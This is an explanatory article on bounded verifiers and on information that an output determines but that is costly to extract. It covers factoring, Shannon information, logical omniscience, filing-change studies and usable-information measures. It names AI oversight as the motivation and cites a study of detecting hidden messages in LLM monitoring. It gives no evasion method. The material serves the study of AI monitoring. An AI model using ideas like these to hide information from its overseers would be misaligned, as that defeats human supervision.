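# Computationally bounded verifiers and information that is costly to extract from an output

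## What a verifier could work out and what it can afford to work out

A computationally bounded verifier is a person or program that judges an output and can use only a limited amount of computation to do so. The producer of the output may have used far more. Examples are a referee with a weekend to check a long proof and a grading program with two seconds of processor time per answer.

An output often determines the answers to questions that its verifier lacks the time or computing power to work out. For example, a chess position and the rules determine whether White can force a win, but few players could tell. Here, derivable information means a fact that follows from the output and whatever else the verifier already has. The extraction cost is the computation, reading or look-ups needed to find the fact, and a hint is an extra message that states the fact or points to it. The theory comes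 from information theory, complexity theory and cryptography. Researchers who study the supervision of AI systems have adopted it because a capable system may identify things about its own output that a supervisor would need far too long to find.

### The number 8,051

Suppose the producer gives the verifier the number 8,051, and the verifier has to say whether it is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. The simplest method is trial division, dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until one leaves no remainder. The first twenty-two primes, up to 79, all leave a remainder, but the twenty-third, 83, goes into 8,051 exactly 97 times. A verifier limited to twenty divisions stops at 71 without an answer, even though the number itself is enough to determine whether it is prime.

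If the producer adds the hint "83 × 97", the verifier can settle the question with one multiplication, which gives 8,051. The verifier does not have to trust the producer, because a false hint such as "81 × 99" would give 8,019 instead.

The work needed to extract information depends on the verifier's methods as well as on the output. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 8,100 minus 49, or 90² − 7², can factor it in one step as (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Small examples often have shortcuts like this one, so it is more interesting to ask how the gap between finding factors and checking them changes as the numbers grow.

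| Digits in the output | Digits in each factor | Single-digit multiplications to check the hint | Most trial divisions to find the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 1,229 |
| 16 | 8 | 64 | 5,761,455 |
| 32 | 16 | 256 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 617 (2,048 bits) | 309 | 95,481 | more than 10³⁰⁵ |

Doubling the length of the number multiplies the work of checking by four and somewhat more than squares the work of finding. An algorithm runs in what complexity theorists call polynomial time if some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³, bounds the number of steps it takes. School multiplication does, since it takes about n² steps for numbers of n digits. The number of steps in trial division grows with the square root of the number itself, and therefore exponentially with the number of digits.

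Checking whether a large number is prime takes little computation. By a theorem of Fermat's, if 8,051 were prime, 2 raised to the power 8,050 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8,051. It leaves 2,274, which takes a dozen squarings and some doublings to compute, so 8,051 is not prime. Tests built on this idea handle a 2,048-bit number in well under a second, but they don't reveal its factors. Finding the two factors is the hard part at that size, so from here on "the factoring example" means the question of what they are.

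### Whether 2,048 bits is still out of reach

Multiplying two large primes is the usual example of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs. The primes must be large, similar in length and chosen at random, because many other products are easy to factor. Three quarters of the products of two random whole numbers, for instance, are even, so anyone can find a factor. Nobody has proved that multiplication, or any other function, is one-way, but the example only requires that nobody can currently factor such a product when it is 2,048 bits long. That is the minimum length that current practice calls for in RSA, a widely used encryption scheme whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring.

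Trial division is a poor guide to how much computing factoring takes, because much better methods exist. The best for large numbers is the number field sieve. Researchers used it in 2020 to factor the 829-bit challenge number RSA-250, which took the equivalent of 2,700 years on one processor core, according to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on that record, estimated the computing needed for the next challenge number, the 862-bit RSA-260, at roughly three times as much. With trial division, the 33 extra bits would have multiplied the work by about 90,000.

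Two records followed in September 2026. A team at the company Cognition factored RSA-260 with the help of its AI coding system, using the equivalent of about 13.5 years of work on a single graphics processor (GPU). Then Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two factors of an 896-bit number, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, that run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The factors have 135 digits each, but as with the hint "83 × 97", anyone can check them with one multiplication. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second, using the factors copied from Weis's page.

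According to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), both runs used the number field sieve unchanged, and the AI systems contributed engineering. The same paper estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit number would take about $30 million of computing, and that a 2,048-bit number is about 10¹¹ times beyond the reach of non-quantum machines. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys, but Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

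On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithms. Two days earlier, the Financial Times had reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the findings did not break RSA-2048, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). On the public evidence, factoring a 2,048-bit number is still infeasible, but the methods are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how much safety margin is left. A large quantum computer would make the factoring feasible. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* gives a recent estimate that such a machine would need 10,000 physical qubits, its basic building blocks. The largest array of the relevant type has 6,100,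 and nobody has yet computed with it.

### Costs that arithmetic does not reduce

A verifier may also be limited in the number of look-ups it can make. Theorists model this with an oracle, a black-box function that the verifier can query but not inspect. Suppose a bank's database has a million accounts, exactly one of them overdrawn. If the database returns one balance per query, and account numbers follow no pattern, the verifier needs about half a million queries on average to find the overdrawn account. A faster processor doesn't reduce that number, but a hint giving the account number reduces it to one. An oracle can also represent human judgment, where a person takes ten minutes to answer each query, or the results of other computations.

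### Why the hint counts for nothing in Shannon's theory

The hint helps the verifier, but it contains no information according to the information theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviews Shannon's theory, in which an outcome with probability P has a surprisal of log 1/P, and the entropy of an uncertain quantity is its average surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. Suppose the producer draws two different primes at random from the twenty-five below 100. All 300 possible pairs are equally likely, so the entropy of the pair is log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. Loosely, a questioner would need a little over eight yes-or-no questions to identify the pair.

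Then the producer announces the product, 8,051. A whole number splits into primes in only one way, so only one pair is possible, and the entropy of the pair given the product is zero. The mutual information between the product and the pair, which is how much learning one reduces the entropy of the other, is therefore the full 8.2 bits. By Shannon's measure, anyone who has the product has all the information about its factors.

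A general rule stands behind this, the data processing inequality. Write X for the output, Y for anything the verifier would like to know, and t for any calculation on the output. Then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information. In words, calculating with data cannot increase what the data reveal about anything else. For a verifier who keeps the output and receives the hint as well, one can say something stronger. Let T = t(X) be the hint, and let H stand for entropy. The information that T adds about Y, once X is known, is

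I(T; Y | X) = H(T | X) − H(T | X, Y).

Since X determines T, no uncertainty about T is left once X is known, and both terms on the right are zero for every choice of Y. Given the output, the hint therefore has zero Shannon information about the factors, whether the number is prime, or anything else the output determines.

The result holds only if the hint is a function of the output alone. If the producer can write either "83 × 97" or "97 × 83", the order can carry one extra bit, such as whether the producer chose the number this morning or last night. The verifier could not compute that bit from 8,051 with any amount of work, so it is new information in Shannon's sense.

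All of this is consistent with Shannon's theory, which concerns how many bits a message needs to get through a channel. The mistake is to read "no Shannon information" as "of no use". In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) trace the difference between Shannon information and usefulness to an assumption in the definition of entropy that whoever does the predicting can use prediction schemes of any complexity. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are noise to an analyst without the key. Xu and colleagues then define a measure that takes the reader's limits into account.

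### Cheap, costly and absent information

When people complain that they "could not have known" something about an output, the information may have been absent, or it may have been present but required more computation to extract than they could do. A third kind of information is present and easy to extract.

A verifier can extract some of the information in an output with far less computation than it has available. For example, if the producer's covering note misspells "divisible" as "divisable", the verifier can detect the error just by reading the note.

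Costly information is also present in the output, but extracting it takes more computation than the verifier has. Examples are the factors of a 2,048-bit number and, for a verifier limited to twenty divisions and no cleverer method, the factors of 8,051.

Absent information does not follow from anything the verifier has. Examples are the producer's private intention in choosing 8,051 and the content of a text the verifier has never seen.

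Information is costly to extract, rather than absent, if unlimited computation on what the verifier holds would recover it. The factors of 8,051 are costly in this sense, since trial division would eventually find them. The producer's intention in sending the number is absent. A verifier with endless time could list every motive that might lead someone to send 8,051, and perhaps judge some more probable than others, but could not determine which was the actual one. In Shannon's terms, a costly fact has zero entropy given everything the verifier holds, while an absent fact has entropy above zero.

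"What the verifier holds" includes any oracle it may query, so the test has to allow unlimited queries as well as unlimited arithmetic. This makes the overdrawn account costly rather than absent. A question's class can also depend on the verifier's situation. Whether a paragraph repeats a passage from an obscure book is a costly question for a verifier with access to a library that holds the book, but an absent one for a verifier with no access to any copy, however fast its computer.

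The appearance of an output reveals little about whether its content is costly to extract or absent. Suppose a reader has two encrypted messages that both look like gibberish. The sender encrypted the first using RSA with a public key that the reader knows. With unlimited computation, the reader could factor the number in that key, rebuild the private key and decrypt the message, so its content is costly. The sender encrypted the second with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Its content is absent, because for every possible message of that length, some key would have produced the same ciphertext. Even with unlimited computation, the reader could only list all messages of that length, and the ciphertext would give no reason to prefer one of them.

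When information is present but too hard for a verifier to extract unaided, the verifier can sometimes check a hint against what it already has. For example, it can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they are factors of 8,051, so it doesn't need to trust the producer. It can't check a hint this way if the information is absent, as when a producer reports its own intention, so it has to trust the producer or look for new evidence.

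The test is a thought experiment, however, and a bounded verifier cannot always carry it out. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. As Finzi and colleagues explain, a generator is secure if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish its strings from truly random ones with more than a negligible advantage. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist. Suppose the producer hands over a million bits that came either from a known generator of this kind with a 256-bit seed or from a million coin tosses. A verifier with unlimited computation could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds and almost certainly determine which it was. To a verifier restricted to polynomial time, the bits would look random in both cases, so it could not tell whether they came from a seed.

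## Why a fact you could have derived can still be news

Philosophers have their own argument that derivable information is worthless, and it does not depend on Shannon's theory. It has three steps:

1. To inform someone is to rule out possibilities that they had left open.
2. A fact that follows from the output holds in every possibility compatible with the output.
3. Telling that fact to someone who has the output therefore rules out nothing, so it does not inform them.

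For example, 8,051 has only one pair of prime factors, so the hint "83 × 97" rules out no possibilities that the number hadn't already ruled out.

D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, measure the information in a statement by its surprisal, which is zero for a statement that is true in every possible situation. "If the number is 8,051, its prime factors are 83 and 97" is such a statement, and so is any statement that a theorem follows from its axioms.

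Step 3 also assumes that anyone who has the output has already excluded everything the output excludes. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every consequence of what they know. Real verifiers are not logically omniscient. A verifier who has not factored 8,051 may think it could be prime until the hint rules that out.

### The scandal of deduction

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka wrote in 1973 that if a valid conclusion never adds anything to its premises, any clever freshman will ask what logic and mathematics are for. He called this problem the "scandal of deduction". D'Agostino and Floridi also quote the philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought it nonsense that mathematics could be "merely a matter of getting things down on paper".

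Carl Hempel argued in 1945 that a theorem says nothing beyond its axioms, but may still be psychologically new to people who had not noticed that it followed from them. This is true, but it doesn't distinguish a misspelling in a covering note from the factors of a 2,048-bit number. A reader may be unaware of either, though the factors can be much harder to find.

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation people could recognise valid inferences just by looking. For propositional logic, which covers inferences that depend on "and", "or", "not" and "if", a truth table is such a notation. It lists every combination of true and false for the basic statements, and an inference is valid if the conclusion is true in every row where all the premises are. But the work of inference has moved into writing out the table, which doubles in length with each additional basic statement. With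 sixty basic statements it has about 10¹⁸ rows, and a computer writing a billion rows a second would need more than 36 years to finish it.

Hintikka's own solution distinguishes two kinds of information. Depth information covers everything a statement excludes. Deduction never increases it, and no program can calculate it in general. Surface information is calculable, and it grows when a proof has to bring in new individuals, as when a geometer draws an extra line to prove something about a triangle. Propositional logic has no individuals to bring in, so the two kinds coincide and no inference is informative. Hintikka's solution is therefore unsuitable for the factoring example, because a programmer could write the multiplication of two 1,024-bit numbers as a long propositional formula, and by Hintikka's measure the factors would then add nothing to the product.

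D'Agostino and Floridi extend the idea of depth to propositional logic. They replace the measure behind step 1 with one in which a statement's content depends on how deeply a reasoner can analyze it. At depth 0, each step follows directly from statements the reasoner already has. For example, "Bob wrote the note" follows directly from "Ann or Bob wrote the note" and "Ann did not write it". They compare this to the easy moves in sudoku, where the figures already on the grid determine the next one.

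Suppose a reasoner has three premises: Ann or Bob wrote the note; if Ann wrote it, it is in French; if Bob wrote it, it is in French. These imply that the note is in French, but no depth-0 step reaches that conclusion. The reasoner has to suppose that Ann wrote it and conclude that it is in French, then suppose that she did not, infer that Bob did, and reach the same conclusion. D'Agostino and Floridi call such suppositions virtual information, because the premises do not contain them. This inference has depth 1, and at depth k a reasoner may nest suppositions up to k deep.

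For any fixed k, a program can decide whether a conclusion follows at depth k in a number of steps that grows no faster than n²ᵏ⁺², where n is the length of the inference in symbols. For n = 100, n²ᵏ⁺² is ten thousand at depth 0, a hundred million at depth 1 and a trillion at depth 2. With no limit on depth, the system becomes ordinary propositional logic, and the bound becomes exponential.

The hierarchy therefore ties information to the amount of computation required, at least for propositional logic. But it still assumes that a reasoner at depth 0 knows everything that can be derived at depth 0, so a chain of a million direct steps counts as uninformative, even though a referee could not get through it in a weekend. The hierarchy also doesn't specify what a reasoner should believe about a conclusion beyond the depth it can reach.

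### Probabilities for facts not yet worked out

A verifier who cannot settle a question may still have to judge how likely each answer is. Standard probability theory does not allow such uncertainty about derivable facts, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfect Bayesian, whose beliefs obey all the rules of probability, must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

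The usual defence of the rules of probability is that people who break them will accept bets they are bound to lose. Someone who gives 8,051 a 50% chance of being prime would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is prime, but the ticket can never pay out because 8,051 is 83 × 97.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic standard, under which the rules apply only as far as a person's knowledge of logic goes. The ticket is a sure loss, but the buyer cannot know that before finding the factors, so buying it need not be irrational. Hacking in effect rejects step 2. If a possibility is anything a person has not yet found to be impossible, a fact can follow from the output and still be false in some possibilities. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the rules until someone has a proof does not determine what the probabilities should be before then.

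In the case of 8,051, frequencies give a reasonable answer. Eleven of the hundred numbers from 8,001 to 8,100 are prime, so a verifier who knows roughly how common primes are might begin at 11%. The estimate then changes with each division that leaves a remainder:

| Work done so far | Numbers from 8,001 to 8,100 that would still be in the running | Estimated chance that 8,051 is prime |
|---|---|---|
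| None | 100 | 11% |
| Division by 2 | 50 | 22% |
| Divisions by 2 and 3 | 33 | 33% |
| Divisions by the first twenty primes, up to 71 | 12 | 92% |
| Division by 83, which leaves no remainder | – | 0% |

The estimate rose from 11% to 92% and then fell to zero, though the verifier received nothing new from outside. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "evolving probabilities", and later "dynamic probabilities", for probabilities that change through calculation alone. For example, a chess program's estimate of White's chances changes as the program searches further, even though the position stays the same. Good's approach drops the assumption of logical omniscience, so a rational person's probabilities need not yet reflect everything their information implies.

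It is less clear how a discovery should change someone's probabilities when there are no frequencies to go by. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, examines a simple rule. When a scientist learns that hypothesis h entails evidence e, they set the probability of e given h to 1 and adjust their other probabilities to restore consistency. Suppose h had a probability of 0.4, and h and e together had 0.3. The two must now be equal, but the scientist could lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or raise both to 0.6. The rule doesn't determine whether the discovery counts for or against h.

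### Mercury's orbit and the problem of old evidence

Garber's most serious objection to that rule comes from the history of science. In 1915, Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known for more than 50 years that the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts.

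The philosopher Clark Glymour noticed that Bayes' theorem leaves no room for Einstein's argument. Write T for the theory and e for the anomaly. Since scientists were already certain of e, its probability was 1 with or without the theory, and

P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T).

It seems that old evidence e can never support a new theory T. The rule that Garber examines doesn't help, because the probability of e given T is already 1, so learning that T entails e leaves nothing to adjust.

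Garber thinks Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered a logical connection between the theory and the anomaly. A logically omniscient physicist would have seen the connection as soon as the theory was written down, so could not have learned it later. Garber considers it absurd to demand such omniscience of anyone. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

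To model the discovery, Garber restricts attention to the few statements that matter for the problem at hand. "T entails e" is one of them, and the model treats it as a single unit with no internal structure, so nothing forces its probability to be 0 or 1. The only special requirement is that anyone certain of both T and "T entails e" must also be certain of e. Garber gives a numerical example, in which e already has probability 1:

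| | T entails e | T does not entail e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

A physicist with these probabilities gives the theory a 40% chance. After learning that the theory entails the anomaly, the physicist keeps only the first column, and the theory's probability rises to 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. Like Hacking, Garber rejects step 2 by allowing possibilities that logic would exclude.

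This shows that a derivable fact can support a theory, but the size and direction of the change depend on the numbers in the table. If the first row were 0.1 and 0.3 and the second 0.3 and 0.3, both totals would still be 0.4, but the discovery would lower the theory's probability to 25%. Garber proves that suitable numbers always exist, and leaves it to historical research to establish whether Einstein's beliefs resembled them. Glymour agreed that discovering the connection was what mattered, but replied that the interesting task was to say what kind of connection makes evidence relevant, and that degrees of belief contribute little to that task.

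### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a general method for assigning the probabilities that Hacking and Garber leave open. They imagine a market with a share for every mathematical statement, worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of a share is the reasoner's probability for that statement, so 50 cents means 50%. A slow process of deduction proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

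Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for one digit after another. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader who sells one share for each digit takes in 50 cents every time and pays out 10 cents on average, so the profits grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore has to lower the price towards 10 cents before anyone has calculated the digits, unless some efficient method can predict them.

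This is a weaker version of the betting argument. It requires a reasoner to avoid systematic exploitation by traders whose computation is also limited, but not to avoid every bet that is bound to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard and prove that its probabilities become fully consistent in the limit of infinite time. A reasoner can therefore approach logical omniscience over time, and a proof can be news to any reasoner that has not reached it.

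But the standard applies only to the long run. A logical inductor could have absurd prices for the first thousand days and still qualify, so the theory guarantees nothing about what a verifier should believe about a particular number by a given deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical. It uses resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on.

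### When a hint is worth the time it takes to read

Even if a hint is news, it may not be worth reading. For an ideal reasoner, free evidence never has negative expected value, as Good proved in 1967. Let EU(a) be the expected value of an action a at present, and EU(a | e) its expected value after evidence e. The theorem states that

maxₐ EU(a) ≤ Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e).

The left side is the value of choosing the best action now, and the right side is the average value of choosing after seeing the evidence. Whatever the evidence is, the action that looked best beforehand is still available, so choosing after seeing it does at least as well on average. The two sides are equal if the evidence never changes the choice. A derivable hint never changes an ideal reasoner's choice, so its value to that reasoner is exactly zero.

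A limited reasoner can gain from the same hint, but has to spend time on it. Suppose a reviewer must accept or reject an output that has a 20% chance of containing a serious error. Accepting a sound output earns $100, accepting a faulty one loses $300, and rejecting earns nothing. If the reviewer accepts without checking, the expected value is

0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $300 = $20.

Now the producer attaches a note about a derivable fact. It exposes half of all serious errors and never raises a false alarm. A reviewer who could absorb the note instantly would reject whenever it exposed an error and otherwise accept, for an expected value of

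0.8 × $100 − 0.1 × $300 = $50.

The note is worth $30 before counting the time it takes. If the reviewer's time is worth $4 a minute, a note that takes five minutes gives a net gain of $10, while one that takes ten minutes gives a net loss of $10. The reviewer breaks even at seven and a half minutes.

Reading a hint can also displace a better check. Suppose the reviewer has already set aside ten minutes for this output, time that has no other use, and could run a test that catches nine errors in ten. The test brings the expected value to 0.8 × $100 − 0.02 × $300 = $74. If reading the note takes all ten minutes, the expected value is $50 instead, so the note lowers it by $24 even though everything in the note is true and relevant.

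This is consistent with Good's theorem, which applies only to evidence that is free to obtain and use. The reviewer could make these comparisons only because the example included the numbers. In practice, a verifier would have to spend some of its budget estimating whether a note is worth the rest, and that estimate can be wrong.

### Changes in company filings that investors overlooked

Financial markets provide evidence on whether people use facts they could derive, because company filings are public and investors can lose money by overlooking something in them. Under the efficient markets hypothesis, share prices fully reflect all public information. Bloomfield (2002), in *The "incomplete revelation hypothesis" and financial reporting*, proposes instead that prices reflect a fact less completely the harder it is to extract from public data. This matters for accounting rules such as those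 on employee stock options. If a company reports the cost of the options only in a footnote, investors can subtract it from profits themselves. In an efficient market, share prices would be the same if the company did the subtraction for them.

In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) studied whether investors notice changes in the wording of company reports. They compared each annual and quarterly report that US companies filed from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's report for the same period a year earlier. They used four measures of similarity, based on the words that two reports share or the edits needed to turn one into the other. On one measure, where 1 means identical, "We expect demand to increase" scores 0.91 against "We expect worldwide demand to increase" and 0.40 against "We expect weakness in sales".

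Each month, Cohen and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by how much their reports had changed. They then calculated the return from buying shares in the group that had changed least and betting against the group that had changed most. This strategy earned 0.18% to 0.45% a month with companies weighted equally, and up to 0.58% with companies weighted by size. Adjusting for standard risk factors did not remove the effect. When they measured changes to the risk section alone, the return reached 1.88% a month, although they consider the comparison between sections only suggestive.

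Prices did not react when the reports came out. The gap opened gradually over the following six months and did not reverse. Of the changes, 86% were negative in tone.

Their main example is the medical products company Baxter. In its annual report of February 2010, Baxter mentioned recalls 50% more often than the year before, and its Colleague infusion pump 182% more often. It also changed its warning of possible "additional charges" for the pump to "substantial additional charges". The share price did not respond to the report, but fell by more than 20% around late April and early May, when the New York Times reported on tighter regulation of such pumps and then on a recall of Baxter's.

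Readers could have derived from the report that its wording had changed, which was evidence of trouble to come, but they could not have derived the recall itself. Finding the change took very little computation, since software can compare two documents in seconds, and Cohen and colleagues used Track Changes in Microsoft Word for one of their measures. The greater demand was on human attention, because somebody had to think of making the comparison and then work out what the changes meant, for thousands of companies whose annual reports averaged 44,430 words.

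Two further results suggest inattention. Cohen and colleagues used download records from the US regulator to estimate how many readers had fetched both the current and the previous report. Changes predicted later returns less strongly when more readers had done so, although this was statistically significant for only two of the four measures. The link between changes and later returns was also concentrated in the roughly two thirds of reports that lacked phrases such as "compared to last year". Such phrases are hints that direct readers to a comparison they could have made themselves. But companies choose whether to include them, and those that do may differ in other ways.

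Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attentive Options Traders*, challenge the idea that investors in general missed the changes. In the weeks after a company filed a heavily changed annual report, put options that protect against a large fall in its share price became more expensive relative to other options on the same shares. This suggests that some traders had read the changes and were betting on bad news. The researchers also found that the delay in share prices occurred mainly in companies with tradable options, with no significant delay in the others. They explain that informed traders prefer options where they exist, and that obstacles to trading between the options and stock markets keep the news from reaching the share price quickly.

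Cohen and colleagues had argued that such obstacles were not an important cause, because the companies with the most changes were fairly large and cheap to bet against. The two studies therefore conflict on why share prices adjusted slowly, but their findings on who used the information are compatible. Some options traders extracted it within weeks of the filing, while people who bought the shares during those weeks paid prices that did not yet reflect it.

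## Measuring information for a reader with limited computing power

The options traders and the people who bought the shares had access to the same company reports, but the traders learned more from them. Shannon's measure gives the same amount of information for both groups, because it depends only on the probabilities of the data. Other measures also depend on what a reader can compute from the data.

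### Predictive V-information

Xu and colleagues start from a prediction game. A reader gives a probability to each possible value of an unknown quantity Y, with or without seeing some data X. The reader's penalty is the surprisal of the true value, which is 1 bit if the reader gave that value a probability of 50% and 2 bits if the reader gave it 25%.

V, which Xu and colleagues call a predictive family, is the set of prediction methods available to the reader. Each method f takes an input x, or a blank input, and returns probabilities for Y. For example, V might contain either every program that finishes within a second or every linear formula.

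V has to meet one condition, called optional ignorance. The reader must always be able to ignore the data, so if some method in V can return a certain set of probabilities, V must also contain a method that returns those probabilities whatever the input, including a blank one.

The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest average cost that the methods in V can achieve:

Hᵥ(Y | X) = inf E[log 1/f[x](y)] over all f in V.

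Here f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the true value y after seeing x, E is the average over all cases, and inf means the smallest value, or the limit if no method quite reaches it. The V-entropy with no data, Hᵥ(Y), uses the blank input instead of x. Predictive V-information is the difference between the two:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X).

V-information equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible method. Removing methods from V can raise the V-entropy but never lower it. V-information is never negative, because the reader can ignore unhelpful data. The reviewer who lost $24 by reading a true and relevant note instead of running a better test did not ignore the note. V-information in effect assumes that readers know which messages to skip.

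### The parity of four coin flips

Suppose someone flips a fair coin four times and records 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Y is the parity of the flips, which is 1 if the number of heads is odd and 0 if it is even. The reader has the full record, X, but may look at only two items in it, so V contains every method that looks at no more than two items and predicts the probabilities of Y's values from them.

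With no data, the two parities are equally likely, and the reader does best by giving each a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. A reader who gave one of them 90% would have a loss of 0.15 bits when right and 3.32 bits when wrong, or 1.74 bits on average.

Looking at two flips does not help. If they are 1 and 0, the other two could be 00, 01, 10 or 11, and two of these four cases make the total odd. The same is true for any two flips and any result, so the cost is still 1 bit:

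Iᵥ(X → Y) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Now the producer adds a hint T, the parity of the first three flips. If the flips are 1, 0, 1 and 1, then T is 0, because the first three include two heads. The reader looks at T and at the fourth flip. An even number of heads plus one more makes an odd number, so Y is 1. This method always gives the right answer, at a cost of zero. For a reader who already has X, the usable information that T adds is

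Iᵥ(T → Y | X) = Hᵥ(Y | X) − Hᵥ(Y | X, T) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

By Shannon's measure T adds 0 bits, since it is a function of the flips. The value of the hint depends on how many items the reader may look at:

| Items the reader may look at | Usable bits in the flips | Usable bits in the flips and the hint | Usable bits that the hint adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
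| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A reader with one look cannot use the hint, and a reader with four looks does not need it. The hint also has to save the reader enough looks. The parity of the first two flips, for example, would help a reader with three looks but not a reader with two.

*Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) subtracts Shannon entropy from V-entropy to isolate the uncertainty that comes from the reader's limits. This difference, which the paper calls the "V-entropy gap", is positive for information that is hard for the reader to extract. For the parity given the flips, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, so the limit on looking accounts for all the uncertainty. If Y were a fifth fair flip that nobody had recorded, both entropies would be 1 bit and the gap would be zero.

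### Processing and direction

Computing T from the flips raises the usable information from 0 bits to 1, so the data processing inequality fails for V-information. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage in machine learning, where a network turns an image's pixels into features from which even a simple formula can predict what the image shows.

V-information also depends on the direction of prediction. The mutual information between the flips and their parity is 1 bit either way, but a reader limited to two looks gets 0 usable bits about the parity from the flips. If the reader instead has the parity and must predict all four flips, one look at the parity rules out eight of the sixteen equally likely sequences. This reduces the reader's uncertainty from 4 bits to 3, so the parity gives 1 usable bit about the flips. One-way functions create much larger asymmetries for a reader limited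 to polynomial time.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions. Researchers estimate V-information by fitting methods from V to a sample of cases. Xu and colleagues prove that if V is not too complex, the error in this estimate typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so using a hundred times as many cases cuts the error to about a tenth.

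*When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses the conditional version to measure how much a text adds to forecasts made from past figures. V consists of linear formulas, for which V-information becomes R², the share of the variation in Y that the predictions account for. If the figures alone gave an R² of 0.60 and the figures with the text gave 0.65, the text would add 0.05. The result depends on how a program turns the text into numbers, because a linear formula may be able to use one numerical representation and not another.

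### Gains in accuracy or money

A verifier usually has to make a decision, and better probabilities don't always lead to better decisions. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, a paper about detecting hidden messages, therefore replace the prediction cost with any utility function u. A method d now returns a response, which could be an answer or an action, and u(Y, d) is the value of that response when the truth is Y. The usable information in a message Z, for a reader who already has X, is the gain in the best achievable average utility:

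Iᵥ(Z → Y | X) = sup E[u(Y, d[X, Z])] − sup E[u(Y, d[X])],

where sup means the largest value that any method in V reaches or approaches. If the responses are probabilities and u is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, this is ordinary V-information.

In the parity example, with accuracy as the utility, the hint raises the best result from 50% to 100%, so it is worth 50 percentage points. The note about serious errors was worth $30 to the reviewer by the same measure, with dollars as the utility and before counting reading time.

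A message can improve a reader's predictions and still have no dollar value. The reviewer initially put the chance of a serious error at 20% and should accept whenever that chance is below 25%. Suppose a different note is equally likely to move the chance to 16% or to 24%. The note improves the reviewer's predictions by about 0.007 bits on average, but it has no dollar value because the reviewer accepts in either case.

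The choice of V also matters here. Anwar and colleagues point out that a message in French is useless to readers who understand only English, however much Shannon information it contains. In their experiments, a trusted reader given a larger budget recovered more usable information.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

V-information is calculated as if the reader uses the best method in V, however hard it was to find. In the parity example, the reader has to know that the useful pair of items is the hint and the fourth flip. Someone who picked two of the five items at random would choose that pair one time in ten. Finzi and colleagues raise the general objection that V-entropy limits the time for making a prediction but not the time for finding the method.

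They count the length of the method as part of the cost. Consider programs P that assign probabilities to data, and that can calculate these probabilities and generate samples from them within a time limit T. To send someone the data X, a sender could first send P, which takes |P| bits, and then use its probabilities to compress the data, which takes log 1/P(X) bits. Let P* be the program that minimises the average total,

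|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

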